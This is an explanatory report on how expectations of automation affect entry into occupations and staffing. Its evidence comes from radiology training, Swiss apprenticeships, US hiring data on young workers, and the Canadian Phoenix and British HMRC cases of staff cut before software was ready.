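If British hospitals had taken no radiology trainees from 2017 onwards, the National Health Service would have had about 600 fewer consultant radiologists by the end of 2025, a loss of about one in seven, according to a rough estimate based on the British census. The number of radiology residents grew by about 5% a year to 2,137 in 2025, so there were about 1,700 five years earlier. Training takes 5.8 years on average, which implies that about 290 people started each year. With no new trainees from 2017, the last ones would have qualified around 2022, and three annual groups,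 or about 870 people, would have been missing by the end of 2025. About 94% of trainees finish, and roughly three-quarters of those become consultants in the health service within two years.

The shortfall in 2025 would have been about 40%, the level forecast for 2030, instead of 32%. Hospitals might have recruited more radiologists from abroad, but they would also have lost the work that residents do reading scans while they train.

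If the health service had stopped training radiologists in 2017 and started again in 2022, after seeing that it still needed them, the first new specialists would not qualify until about 2028. By then it would have about 1,000 fewer consultants than it otherwise would. In the United States, where residency takes about five years including a first year of general medicine, a halt from the 2017 Match onwards would have meant about 5,500 fewer new radiologists by the middle of 2026.

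### Occupations with less protection

The people who ran radiology training did not follow Hinton's advice, and American programmes offered 15% more posts in 2026 than in 2018. Radiology therefore shows that a famous forecast does not automatically drive people out of an occupation, but it is weak evidence of what happens when employers believe the forecast too. Some radiologists do believe it. *The Grouser in the Radiology Reading Room* (Postal, 2026) repeats a social media story about a senior radiologist who opposed taking new residents because they would not be able to compete with AI by the time they finished. Most of the radiologists who replied laughed it off.

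Employers can also stop hiring newcomers for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2025, 38% of British radiology departments had a recruitment freeze, twice as many as the year before, and the college blames a lack of money. One radiologist who passed the final specialist exams in March could not get a job until December because hospitals kept cancelling posts. A researcher looking only at hiring figures could easily mistake such freezes for a response to automation.

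The staff who take the scans are also scarce. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, estimates that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 radiologic technologists, roughly 600 fewer than is normal for a labour market its size. One local hospital system is starting an 18-month course for its own employees, so it can address a shortage of technologists much faster than one of radiologists. Jones, who helps run such training, also suggests that AI may be taking over the routine work that beginners learn from, but offers no evidence that this has happened in imaging.

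Few threatened occupations are as well protected as radiology, so the fact that radiologists stayed is little reason to expect call-centre workers to stay. Call-centre workers earn far less, need no licence and have no applicants waiting to replace them if they leave. Their employers can also cut their jobs within weeks of buying new software.

Even in radiology, the outcome is still uncertain. The recent fall in American applicants came as AI was improving quickly, and most people who won training posts in 2026 will qualify in 2031. If fear of AI is causing the fall and the fall continues, hospitals will not run short of new radiologists until the 2030s.

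## Young entrants and older workers in occupations exposed to AI

Hinton's forecast concerned a single medical specialty. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people in many office jobs had reason to wonder whether AI would take over their work too. Economists call an occupation "exposed" to AI if current systems could do, or greatly speed up, a large share of its tasks. For example, bookkeeping is highly exposed, while bricklaying is not.

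Data on applications and vacancies can show whether fewer young people are entering an occupation because they are avoiding it or because employers are hiring less. If young people are avoiding the work, applications fall while vacancies hold steady, and employers may have to raise pay. If employers are hiring less, vacancies fall and more applicants compete for each job. A drop in hiring is easier to reverse, since an employer can lift a hiring freeze in a week but cannot bring back students who chose another degree three years ago.

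### Swiss apprentices after ChatGPT

Most young people in Switzerland start a three- or four-year apprenticeship after compulsory school, in one of about 240 occupations. They begin looking roughly a year ahead, so ChatGPT appeared just as many of them were deciding. Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter (2023), in *This Time It's Different*, counted daily searches from January 2021 to June 2023 on the national website where most training firms advertise apprenticeships. After ChatGPT's launch, searches fell by about 8%, allowing for the season, school holidays and the popularity of each occupation. The number of advertised apprenticeships did not change significantly, so the drop came from the applicants.

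Searches fell by about 14% for occupations that consist mainly of cognitive tasks and by 5% for mainly manual ones. They fell by about 15% for the quarter of occupations that require the most skill in the local language, compared with 5% for the quarter that require the least. The larger drops apparently occurred because young people had noticed that chatbots are good at cognitive and language tasks.

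Their fears did not match Frey and Osborne's older expert ratings of automation risk. Searches fell by 11% for occupations rated low-risk and by 7% for those rated high-risk, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. Cavounidis and colleagues used the same ratings to look for threatened occupations before 2020, but the ratings may misidentify which jobs have been threatened since ChatGPT's release.

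The whole country heard about ChatGPT at once, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Their model also allows the general level of searches to differ from year to year, and all of 2023 came after the launch, so the 8% estimate seems to rest mainly on how December 2022 compared with December 2021. In the version published in *Labour Economics*, Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter (2025) added other methods and still found a strong decline in the short and medium term.

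Even so, young people signed as many apprenticeship contracts as before. The researchers found signs that the quality of applicants had dropped, particularly for commercial employees, an office job and Switzerland's most widely offered apprenticeship. As in British radiology, there were enough applicants to fill the places even after some lost interest, but firms may have had to accept people they would once have rejected. Goller told Swissinfo that interest had moved from office work to manual trades such as masonry. Searches for manual occupations also fell, so that shift was relative.

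### Students of computing and languages

US enrolment in computer and information science fell in the year to autumn 2026, by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total enrolment rose by 0.2%, and enrolment in health subjects at four-year colleges rose by 6.2%. The Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* recorded falls in computer science enrolment of between 3.6% and 14% the year before, depending on the type of institution and degree.

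The decline follows a long boom. At the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, the number of computer science undergraduates rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 in 2025, still nearly twice the 2015 figure. MarketWatch (2026) reports that Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in their final year and 34 in the year below. Some students have also moved to related subjects. Data science and data analytics had nearly 80,000 students by autumn 2025 and were still growing, according to the Clearinghouse's *Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education*.

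Students may be turning away from computer science because of the current job market rather than forecasts of automation. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) notes that firms had already slowed their hiring of entry-level developers. Either way, the United States will have fewer computer science graduates around 2030. But students put off by weak hiring may return when it recovers, while those who expect AI to write the code probably won't.

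AI looks like the obvious cause of recent closures in university translation teaching. The Israeli newspaper *Globes* reported in June 2026 that Bar-Ilan University had closed its translation department (Weinreb, 2026). Ma Liang, a professor at Peking University, lists seven Chinese universities that have merged or reorganised their foreign-language schools. In an opinion article, *AI Is Here, and Foreign Languages Won't Be the Only Majors to Disappear* (2026), Ma blames AI for weak recruitment and a sharp fall in demand for translators.

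But in Britain students were losing interest in languages well before ChatGPT. French courses have lost 33% of their students since 2014–15 and German courses 29%, according to Times Higher Education's *Is AI the final nail in the coffin for modern languages?*. Applications for modern languages fell by 17% between 2018–19 and 2023–24, the largest drop of any subject area. The researcher Claudio Fantinuoli dates the start of the decline to about 2010, especially in Europe, and doubts that career prospects drew most students to translation. AI may have worsened the decline, but figures for all language students cannot show how many future translators it put off.

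Universities are also closing courses that could train new translators. Since 2014, 28 British universities have closed modern languages degrees, according to the Institute of Translation and Interpreting's *The strategic case for languages in UK higher education* (2026). The University of Nottingham will close its languages department despite strikes and protests (*Nottingham confirms course closures with hundreds of jobs affected*, Times Higher Education, October 2026), and the University of Leicester appears to be closing its translation centre, according to Slator's *Uncertainty Looms Over Parts of England's Languages and Translation Education*. If interest in translation revived, universities would first have to find lecturers and rebuild the courses, which would add years to the time it takes to train translators.

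### Fewer jobs for young Americans

The best-known evidence on hiring comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other American firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records for the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The number in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. In July 2025, this gap was 15%.

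Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%. The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them rather than pushing more of them out. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in others.

Pay gives some indication of whether employers were hiring fewer young workers or fewer young people were applying. If applicants were avoiding exposed occupations, employers would be expected to offer them higher pay, known as an obsolescence rent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious relationship between exposure and starting pay for young workers, which points to employers rather than applicants. This is only a rough test, because pay adjusts slowly and the records leave out bonuses and shares.

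Employment growth also varied with how people use AI. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, estimates for each occupation how often people have Claude do a task for them and how often they use it to help them do the task themselves. For each standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of use in which Claude did the task, growth in young workers' employment was about 10 percentage points lower. Use of Claude for help had no such association with young workers' employment, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster where this use was common.

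### Interest rates, the pandemic boom and education

Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI diagnosis "flawed". One rival explanation is higher interest rates. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and firms hire less when borrowing costs more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by allowing for differences between occupations. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records since 2018. The ranges are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

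| Differences allowed for | Gap in employment growth, percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make almost no difference in this test. The measure of sensitivity to rates dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. But the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked. In an earlier reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues accepted that rates affect overall employment but argued that they explain little of the extra fall in hiring of beginners.

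Firms may also have hired too many people during the pandemic and later corrected for it, but that alone would not explain the whole decline. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, compared with 2018–19. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022, then continued for another 17 points. The gap was also about the same excluding computer occupations, and only slightly smaller excluding technology firms, where one might expect over-hiring to matter most.

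Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees halves the gap, and the remaining half could be due to chance. This may be because AI is best at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, in which case education is part of how AI affects jobs. Or something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted studies during the pandemic. Degrees cannot explain everything, since exposed occupations where fewer than 30% of staff had a degree also lost young workers.

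A general slowdown in hiring could also explain the gap. When firms neither hire nor dismiss many people, beginners suffer most because they need vacancies, while older workers only need to keep their jobs. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so their recruits tend to be looking for a first job in their early twenties. Yet Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21, although that group is small and its figures fluctuate.

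The size of the gap outside ADP's client firms is much less certain. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was only 2.2 percentage points from 2022 to 2024 and could have been zero. In ADP's records for a comparable period, it was 13.2 points. ADP's sample has an unusually high share of large firms. The discrepancy is mostly in education, health care and public administration, according to a summary by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). The comparison ends in 2024, and the gap in ADP's records widened in 2025 and 2026.

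Research elsewhere is mixed too. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* cites Arntz and colleagues, who attribute the weak employment of young Germans mainly to the recession. It also cites Ando and colleagues, who found that online job advertisements across 110 economies fell more in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior than for senior posts. Hiring of young people has clearly slumped at many large American firms, but AI could account for anywhere from a small part to most of that decline.

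### What German employers plan

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* also describes an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms in the summer of 2026. Each manager imagined that their firm had a lasting need for more capacity in work beginners usually do. Some read about standardised tasks, such as maintaining data, and others about tasks that need judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. They then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. The average for standardised tasks was 3.2, and the need for judgement lowered the rating by 0.54 points, so managers saw some junior work as more replaceable than other junior work. But if firms use AI for the simple tasks, beginners will have to start with the difficult ones.

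Before reading the scenario, the managers said how they expected AI to affect their own hiring over the next two years. About 31% expected to hire fewer beginners, and 5.5% expected to hire more. For experienced staff, the shares were 25% and 10%. Most expected no change for either group.

Among firms whose revenue had fallen and seemed likely to fall again, 42% expected AI to reduce their hiring of beginners, compared with 28.5% of firms whose revenue was neither steadily rising nor steadily falling. A struggling firm may turn to AI to save on wages, or it may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, so the effects of a recession and of automation are hard to separate even in managers' own accounts. The German government sees prolonged economic uncertainty as the greater danger to training places and does not think that AI yet threatens entry to IT careers, according to heise online's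 *Federal Government: AI does not yet endanger IT career entry*.

These were only expectations, and employers do not always act on them. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, tested whether a warning about automation changes what employers do. They surveyed German tax advisors between November 2024 and April 2025 and showed a random selection of them official estimates that computers could already do 100% of the core tasks of tax clerks and 62% of those of tax advisors. Many had guessed much lower and raised their estimates.

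The new information did not change employers' plans to hire or dismiss staff, and the researchers found no change in the vacancies these employers advertised. More of them planned to train their staff instead. This is direct evidence that employers can expect automation without cutting jobs early. But German tax offices have struggled for years to find clerks, and an employer with plenty of applicants might have acted differently.

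Swiss employers seem to be advertising fewer jobs for beginners. The Next Web's *Swiss study finds fewer job ads for career starters* reports an analysis of 7.3 million advertisements. In 2025, the number for people starting their careers was nearly a third below its 2019 to 2022 average. The Swiss apprentices who kept signing contracts may therefore find it harder to get a job once they qualify.

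### Have experienced workers left?

The ADP records show no wave of early exit among experienced staff by June 2026. Since 2022, the rate at which people leave their jobs has fallen in every age group, in both exposed and less exposed occupations. Among workers aged 50 and over, employment grew about 1 percentage point less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, though the true difference could plausibly be anything from 7 points less to 5 points more. Records like these are better evidence than surveys about intentions to quit, because many people who say they intend to quit end up staying.

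Some workers could still be retiring early without it showing in the figures. Retirements, resignations and dismissals are counted together, so departures can fall even if more people retire, as long as fewer resign to take another job. The oldest group also covers everyone from 50 to 69, so its total would hardly change if firms hired more people in their fifties while those in their sixties retired early.

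One result in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* is weak evidence of a problem for older workers. Using Anthropic's data from March 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of workers over 50 had grown more slowly in the occupations where people used Claude most. With later data, the estimate was too imprecise to show whether growth was slower.

Other results suggest that American employers still value experience. Starting pay rose slightly faster for older recruits in exposed occupations, and employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that depend more on tacit knowledge. That pattern held after controlling for education.

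Older Americans also have a reason to stay in their jobs. Many rely on their employer's health insurance until 65, when most become eligible for Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. American records may therefore understate how readily experienced staff would leave in a country with generous early pensions, or with unemployment benefit that lasts until the pension starts.

### Lost experts or a hiring slump

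Software development in the United States is the occupation closest to losing its future experts, because fewer students are choosing the field and employers are hiring fewer beginners. A firm that has hired few beginners since 2022 will have few developers with five or more years' experience at the end of the decade, and fewer new graduates to hire. This could become a shortage, depending on how many developers firms still need, although the number of students is falling from a very high level.

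Britain is also losing future translators, but mostly for reasons that predate ChatGPT. Swiss firms still train as many commercial employees as before, but the risk is that the new generation will be less able.

In exposed clerical jobs, such as bank teller and receptionist, the evidence so far points only to a hiring slump. The slump is not universal, since young workers' employment rose in about 30% of the most exposed fifth of occupations. Nobody has shown that young people are avoiding clerical work. A new receptionist can learn most of the job in weeks or months, so an employer that cut too many staff could recover quickly.

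A hiring slump does more lasting damage in occupations that take years to learn. An accounting graduate who cannot find a first job in 2026 may still take one in 2027, but after five years in another line of work is unlikely to start over in an entry-level job.

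## Canada's Phoenix pay system

Canada's federal government cut the jobs of experienced payroll staff before the software meant to replace them was ready. In 2009 it set out to replace the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees, and in 2016 it launched the new system, Phoenix. By then it had eliminated about 1,200 jobs for pay advisors, who enter changes to people's pay, answer their questions and correct mistakes. After the launch, tens of thousands of employees were paid too much, too little or nothing.

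The main evidence comes from two investigations. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) is an audit for Parliament of how the department in charge built and launched the system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative* (2018) is an independent study by the consultancy Goss Gilroy, which held almost 40 interviews and eight workshops. The auditors did not examine how the government centralised its pay advisors, so the evidence on why advisors left comes mainly from what people told the consultants afterwards.

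The old system needed replacing. Officials had described it as "close to imminent collapse", and it relied on specialised staff who were already leaving at a high rate.

### Twice as many files for each advisor

Between 2012 and early 2016, the government moved the pay work of 46 departments and agencies to a new Pay Centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. At the same time, it had IBM adapt a commercial payroll package, which became Phoenix. The 46 departments and agencies eliminated 1,200 posts, which were replaced by 550 at Miramichi, 460 of them for pay advisors. The government expected to save about 70 million Canadian dollars a year, starting in 2016–17. The other 55 departments and agencies kept their own advisors, about 800 in all.

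Before pay advisors worked together in one centre, each handled the files of 184 employees on average. The department in charge expected this to rise to 200 at the centre, and to 400 with Phoenix. The 46 departments employed 184,000 people, so 460 advisors with 400 files each would be exactly enough. Until Phoenix arrived, the centre took on only half the files, 92,000, or 200 for each advisor. But by July 2015 the department knew that its advisors could manage only about 150 each.

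| Situation | Files per advisor | Files 460 advisors could handle | Files given to the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average before centralisation | 184 | 84,640 | none |
| Plan for the centre with the old system | 200 | 92,000 | 92,000 |
| Actual performance, July 2015 | about 150 | about 69,000 | 92,000 |
| Plan for the centre with Phoenix | 400 | 184,000 | 184,000 |

Seven months before the launch, the centre therefore had 23,000 more files than it could handle. About 7,400 of these reflect a planned increase from 184 to 200 files per advisor that did not happen. The other 15,600 reflect a drop from 184 to 150, a low figure that the Auditor General of Canada attributed largely to a lack of training and experience. At 150 files per advisor, the centre needed about 613 advisors for its existing files. The three executives in charge of Phoenix did not hire more advisors or lower their expectations,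 and they transferred the other 92,000 files anyway.

Most of the planned job cuts depended on automation. With 200 files each, 920 advisors could have served the 46 departments, only 80 fewer than at the old average caseload. The department was counting on Phoenix to make another 460 unnecessary. In a 2012 forecast reproduced in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's study, economies of scale from centralisation alone accounted for $10.8 million of the $78.1 million in estimated annual savings, and the rest required the new software.

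The two investigations give different numbers for the posts lost. The auditors' figure of 1,200 covers every advisor post that the 46 departments eliminated. Subtracting the 460 new advisor posts at Miramichi leaves 740, which probably explains why the consultants wrote of a loss of "over 700" positions. They gave the same number for the advisors notified that the government was cutting their jobs. Neither figure shows how many experienced people left payroll work, since some advisors whose posts were eliminated may have taken new ones at Miramichi.

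### How the government lost its experts

The advisors were sent notices in October 2014 that took effect on 1 April 2016. Unlike teamsters in the 1910s, who could only guess when trucks would replace them, the advisors knew the date in advance. Many began looking for other work, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's study, and the government ran short of advisors before Phoenix was running. Unfinished pay changes piled up and became part of the workload at Miramichi.

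Advisors could also apply to move to the new centre, but many chose not to. Miramichi is a long way from Ottawa, and the government had picked it partly to replace jobs at a firearms centre that was closing. Advisors in Ottawa had often moved between departments, so those who wanted to stay in the city probably had other options.

Some of the early departures had nothing to do with automation, because the government would have lost people who did not want to relocate even if it had moved the pay office to Miramichi and kept the old software. Lesson 17 of the consultants' study mentions both advisors who lost their posts and advisors who found other jobs rather than move, but does not give the number of experienced people who left for each reason.

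According to that lesson, an organisation should keep enough staff, expertise and memory of past practice until a new system is running steadily. The consultants concluded that the project's leaders had expected too much of the software and badly underestimated the advisors' role in getting people paid. Some executives dismissed concerns by saying they were just "replacing a giant calculator". The government had more than 80,000 pay rules, and few people other than the advisors understood how complicated the daily work was.

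These advisors were hard to replace. People told the consultants that a newcomer could take several years to master federal pay. The last recruits had a little over a year before the launch, because the centre finished hiring in January 2015. The department had signed agreements with four community colleges on professional development for advisors only the month before. It also eliminated the departing advisors' posts without first setting up a formal way for them to pass on what they knew. New and experienced staff then had to learn Phoenix while IBM was still changing it, and the complete user manual was not ready until after the launch.

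### Too few advisors to postpone the launch

By early 2016 the executives had plenty of warning. Fourteen departments and agencies, including some of the largest, had raised serious concerns about training, testing and the centre's ability to process pay. Gartner, a consultancy hired by the Treasury Board Secretariat, reported in February that Phoenix might fail to pay people accurately and on time. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay arrangements and keeping the old system running alongside Phoenix.

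Postponing the launch would have required people who could still run the old system. On 29 January 2016, the department told a meeting of more than 30 senior officials that postponement carried several risks. One, according to the Auditor General of Canada, was that the department lacked the money and pay advisors to keep the old system going. The government had let its experts go because it expected Phoenix to work, and their absence was now a reason to launch Phoenix even if it didn't.

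The redundancy notices also created a deadline, because cancelling or delaying them would have breached terms the government had agreed with its unions, unless the most senior officials approved an exception. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's study, before the launch was delayed, the two groups of departments were due to switch to Phoenix in October and December 2015. That would have left at least three months between the second launch and the end of the advisors' jobs. The second group instead switched on 21 April 2016, three weeks after the notices took effect.

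The auditors found that the executives put the schedule and the budget first, so Phoenix might have launched on time even with plenty of advisors. But if the government had still had its advisors, it could at least have delayed the launch.

The Canadian government had also budgeted nothing for a slow start. Like Britain's tax authority, which cut staff before its digital services were ready, it had counted on the savings, and it expected the full amount in the first year. The consultants thought costs would more realistically have risen that year, because departments needed to keep some advisors while everyone learned the new system.

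### Half of employees with the wrong pay

The Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) tracks the number of pay requests waiting at Miramichi. Pay requests include address changes, promotions and corrections of earlier mistakes.

| End of month | Outstanding pay requests | Employees waiting |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | 41,774 | 15,480 |
| January 2016, before the launch | 95,589 | 35,912 |
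| April 2016, after the second launch | 206,223 | 72,182 |
| June 2017 | 494,534 | 152,517 |

Mistakes also became more common. In a sample of employees from across the government, 30% had an error in their pay in April 2016 and 51% had one a year later. By June 2017, the government owed 51,000 employees a total of $228 million, and it had overpaid another 59,000 by a total of $295 million. About 49,000 people had been waiting more than a year for the centre to deal with a request.

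In response, the government hired, reassigned or planned to add nearly 1,400 people to work on pay problems, more than the 1,200 posts it had cut, and it opened new pay offices across the country. In 2017 it expected to spend $540 million on repairs over three years. Duggan's *Fixing Phoenix payroll problems cost Ottawa $5.1-billion, says federal official* (2025) reports that by June 2025 a senior official put the cost of fixing the problems at $5.1 billion. That equals more than 70 years of the savings the government had hoped for. The public may not learn the final sum, because the Treasury Board has recommended that the government stop publishing the costs, according to the union statement *Don't hide the cost of Phoenix* from PSAC.

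### How much of the failure came from losing advisors

Phoenix had serious faults that experienced staff could not have fixed. In 2012 IBM estimated that building and launching the system would cost $274 million, but the approved budget was $155 million. Rather than ask for more money, the executives removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of requests for back pay. The Auditor General of Canada checked 111 of the 984 functions that the department had planned for the launch and found that 30 were missing. Of the other 81, a fifth had failed their tests, and the department had not retested them.

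The department never tested Phoenix as a whole. It had planned a pilot to try Phoenix in one department under real conditions while the old system continued to pay people. In June 2015 the executives cancelled the pilot because Phoenix still had major defects and rescheduling the pilot would have delayed the launch.

Missing back-pay functions were especially harmful because so many federal pay changes are retroactive. More than half of transactions concerned events at least 60 days in the past, but Phoenix worked best when staff entered changes in advance. About a quarter of the outstanding requests in 2017 involved acting pay, which people receive while temporarily doing a more senior job. The department also found after the launch that entering certain data while Phoenix was calculating pay caused errors, so it locked advisors, however experienced, out of parts of the system for about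 five of every ten working days.

Some departments that kept their own pay advisors also had trouble with Phoenix, which suggests that losing staff was not the whole problem. *Phoenix Pay Problems*, the Auditor General of Canada's 2017 audit, looked closely at seven departments and agencies, two of which processed their own pay. All seven had significant difficulty getting accurate information into Phoenix on time. However, the audit gives only one error rate for the whole government, so the departments with their own advisors may still have made fewer mistakes.

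Weak oversight let the faults through. The deputy minister, the department's top official, heard about the project only from the three executives running it, who told him in February 2016 that everything was ready. The department had planned four internal audits of Phoenix but did none. Poor oversight also helps explain the staffing failure, since the same executives knew about both the failed tests and the 23,000 files that Miramichi could not handle.

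Losing the advisors still did harm by itself. Outstanding requests more than doubled in the year before Phoenix launched, so the system could not have caused that increase. Part of the increase came from departments transferring their files to the centre, but the auditors also found that centralisation was already making requests pile up.

Better software would not have closed the gap quickly either. If Phoenix had worked perfectly and doubled the number of files each advisor could handle, as the department hoped, advisors who started at 150 files would have reached 300, enough for 138,000 employees. The centre could not have served the other 46,000, a quarter of the total, until its staff gained experience.

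The software's faults and the shortage of advisors also made each other worse. A month before the launch, a list of Phoenix's known defects had 69 entries, and the temporary solution for most of them was to have advisors do the work by hand. So each function the executives removed increased the need for advisors. But the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's study found that the plan for 550 staff at Miramichi never changed, even as the software's scope shrank.

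Phoenix would probably have gone badly wrong even if all 1,200 advisors had still been in place. Australia had a similar failure in 2010, when a new payroll system for Queensland's health department made significant errors soon after its launch, and the recovery cost more than 1.2 billion Canadian dollars. If the Canadian government had kept its advisors, though, it would have started with a smaller backlog and could have corrected more errors by hand or continued using the old system. Hiring replacements did not quickly make up for the loss. Requests were still accumulating in mid-2017, but many of the new staff were then learning the job, so their slow progress is weak evidence of what 1,200 experienced advisors could have done.

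### Phoenix and its successor in 2026

Ten years after the launch, people still do most of the work that the government expected Phoenix to automate. In the four weeks to 25 March 2026, Pay Centre staff processed 79,000 of 104,000 transactions by hand, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026). Another 206,000 were waiting, 65% fewer than at the peak in January 2018. About 74,000 were within the normal processing time, but 92,000 were more than a year old. The department had aimed to have none that old by March 2026.

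The department's figures may overstate its performance. The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) counted 233,653 overdue transactions in September 2025, compared with about 186,000 in the department's own figures. The higher count includes delays that the department leaves out, such as time spent waiting for another department to correct a form.

The department and the auditors also report accuracy figures that seem to conflict but could both be right. The department reports that pay was 98.4% accurate at the end of 2025, while the auditors found that 29% of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay in 2024–25. If 1.6% of paycheques contained a mistake and the mistakes fell at random, about a third of employees would have at least one in a year of 26 paycheques. In the transactions the auditors examined, about two-thirds of the errors came from entering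 data incorrectly and the rest from processing changes late.

The government now plans to replace Phoenix and more than 30 separate personnel systems with Dayforce, a commercial system. A preliminary estimate puts the cost at $4.2 billion, excluding what departments will spend on the move. Three organisations are due to switch first, in 2027–28. This time the government will run the old and new systems side by side until every department has moved, so it will need staff who can work with Phoenix for several more years. It is also simplifying how departments handle personnel and pay, but by September 2025 it had made little progress in agreeing simpler pay rules with the unions.

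In January 2026 the department brought forward the date for moving the last organisations to Dayforce, from 2034 to March 2031, partly to avoid the expense of running two systems for so long. The Auditor General of Canada warned that this could leave less time to test Dayforce, train employees and clear the backlog, and that uncorrected errors could carry over into the new system.

Job cuts elsewhere in the public service could add to the work in the meantime. PIPSC, a union representing government professionals, expects layoffs and early retirements to produce more pay transactions, and more complicated ones. The department hopes AI will help it process cases faster. For now, when an employee leaves with unused holiday, a pay advisor may well have to calculate the payout.

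## Tax offices that cut staff before digital services were ready

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), also cut staff too early, but unlike the Canadian government with Phoenix, it repaired most of the damage within months by hiring. In 2010 it agreed to cut the annual running costs of its personal-tax work by £193 million, or 24%, by 2014–15. It planned to automate more of Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax from wages, and to move taxpayers to online services and automated phone lines. HMRC expected to need fewer advisers because fewer people would have to speak to one.

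HMRC beat its target, saving £257 million, and cut its personal-tax staff from 26,000 to 15,000. Callers did not suffer for the first few years. Staff answered 79% of calls in 2013–14, up from 48% in 2010–11, according to the National Audit Office's *The quality of service for personal taxpayers* (2016), an audit for Parliament. But HMRC had left most of the savings for the last two years, when it expected demand to be lower. In 2013–14 it introduced automated telephony, and paperless self-assessment for people who file their own tax returns. Demand for telephone advice did not fall, but HMRC still had to stay within its budget, so in 2014–15 it let 5,600 people go, about a quarter of the remaining personal-tax staff.

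That year, staff handled 12% fewer calls than the year before, and the share of calls they answered dropped from 79% to 71%. Together, these figures imply that people made only about 2% fewer calls, so HMRC had cut its staff before the new services had much reduced the demand for phone help.

### Moving back-office staff to the phones

In December 2013, HMRC's board recorded that tight budgets would harm customer service, but concluded that HMRC could cope by moving staff between jobs. During 2014–15, HMRC moved staff who maintained PAYE records to its call centres, and callers would have had even worse service without them.

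The shortage affected tax records instead, and the number of discrepancies waiting for investigation rose from 2.4 million to 4.6 million between March 2014 and March 2015. Of these, 3.2 million were high-priority cases, in which an employee might have paid the wrong amount of tax. The phone figures alone would have understated the shortage, because taxpayers do not call about errors that nobody has found.

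The transfers only delayed the collapse in phone service. Average waiting times tripled in the first seven months of 2015–16. In late October 2015, callers waited an average of 34 minutes on the taxes helpline and 47 minutes on the self-assessment line. HMRC recruited 2,400 people for the helpline that autumn, and by January 2016, when online tax returns were due, the average wait was about five minutes. The recruits also let HMRC resume work on its records, and the number of discrepancies fell below 3 million by December.

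To estimate what the waiting had cost the public, the auditors valued an hour of a caller's time at £17. They calculated that the cost to people who called the taxes helpline rose from £63 million in 2012–13 to £97 million in 2015–16, an increase of £4 for every £1 that HMRC saved on answering calls. This ratio compares callers' losses only with the savings on calls, which it implies were about £8.5 million, a small part of the £257 million HMRC cut from personal tax. The auditors supported the move to online services, but Amyas Morse, who headed the National Audit Office, objected to the timing because HMRC had let call handlers go "before their new approach was working reliably".

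### Lost capacity and lost expertise

HMRC recovered quickly because it had mainly lost capacity, meaning hours of work that a newcomer can do after brief training. An organisation loses expertise when too few of its staff can do a particular task well, however many people it employs. A hospital can replace ten porters within weeks, but hiring more porters would not make up for the loss of its only heart surgeon.

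Whether an employer loses capacity or expertise depends on how long replacements take to train, and many departures involve some of both. Lost capacity is easy to see because it produces queues, but lost expertise can take longer to notice and may first appear as wrong answers or as difficult cases passed from desk to desk. The National Audit Office measured queues and backlogs but not the experience of the staff who left, so HMRC may have lost expertise as well.

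### HMRC relies on digital services again

In 2016 HMRC planned to cut its personal-tax staff by another 34% over five years. This time it had £71 million in extra funding to keep enough people during the first part of the change. Taxpayers did move online, using HMRC's digital accounts and app 199 million times in 2022–23, up from 62 million in 2016–17.

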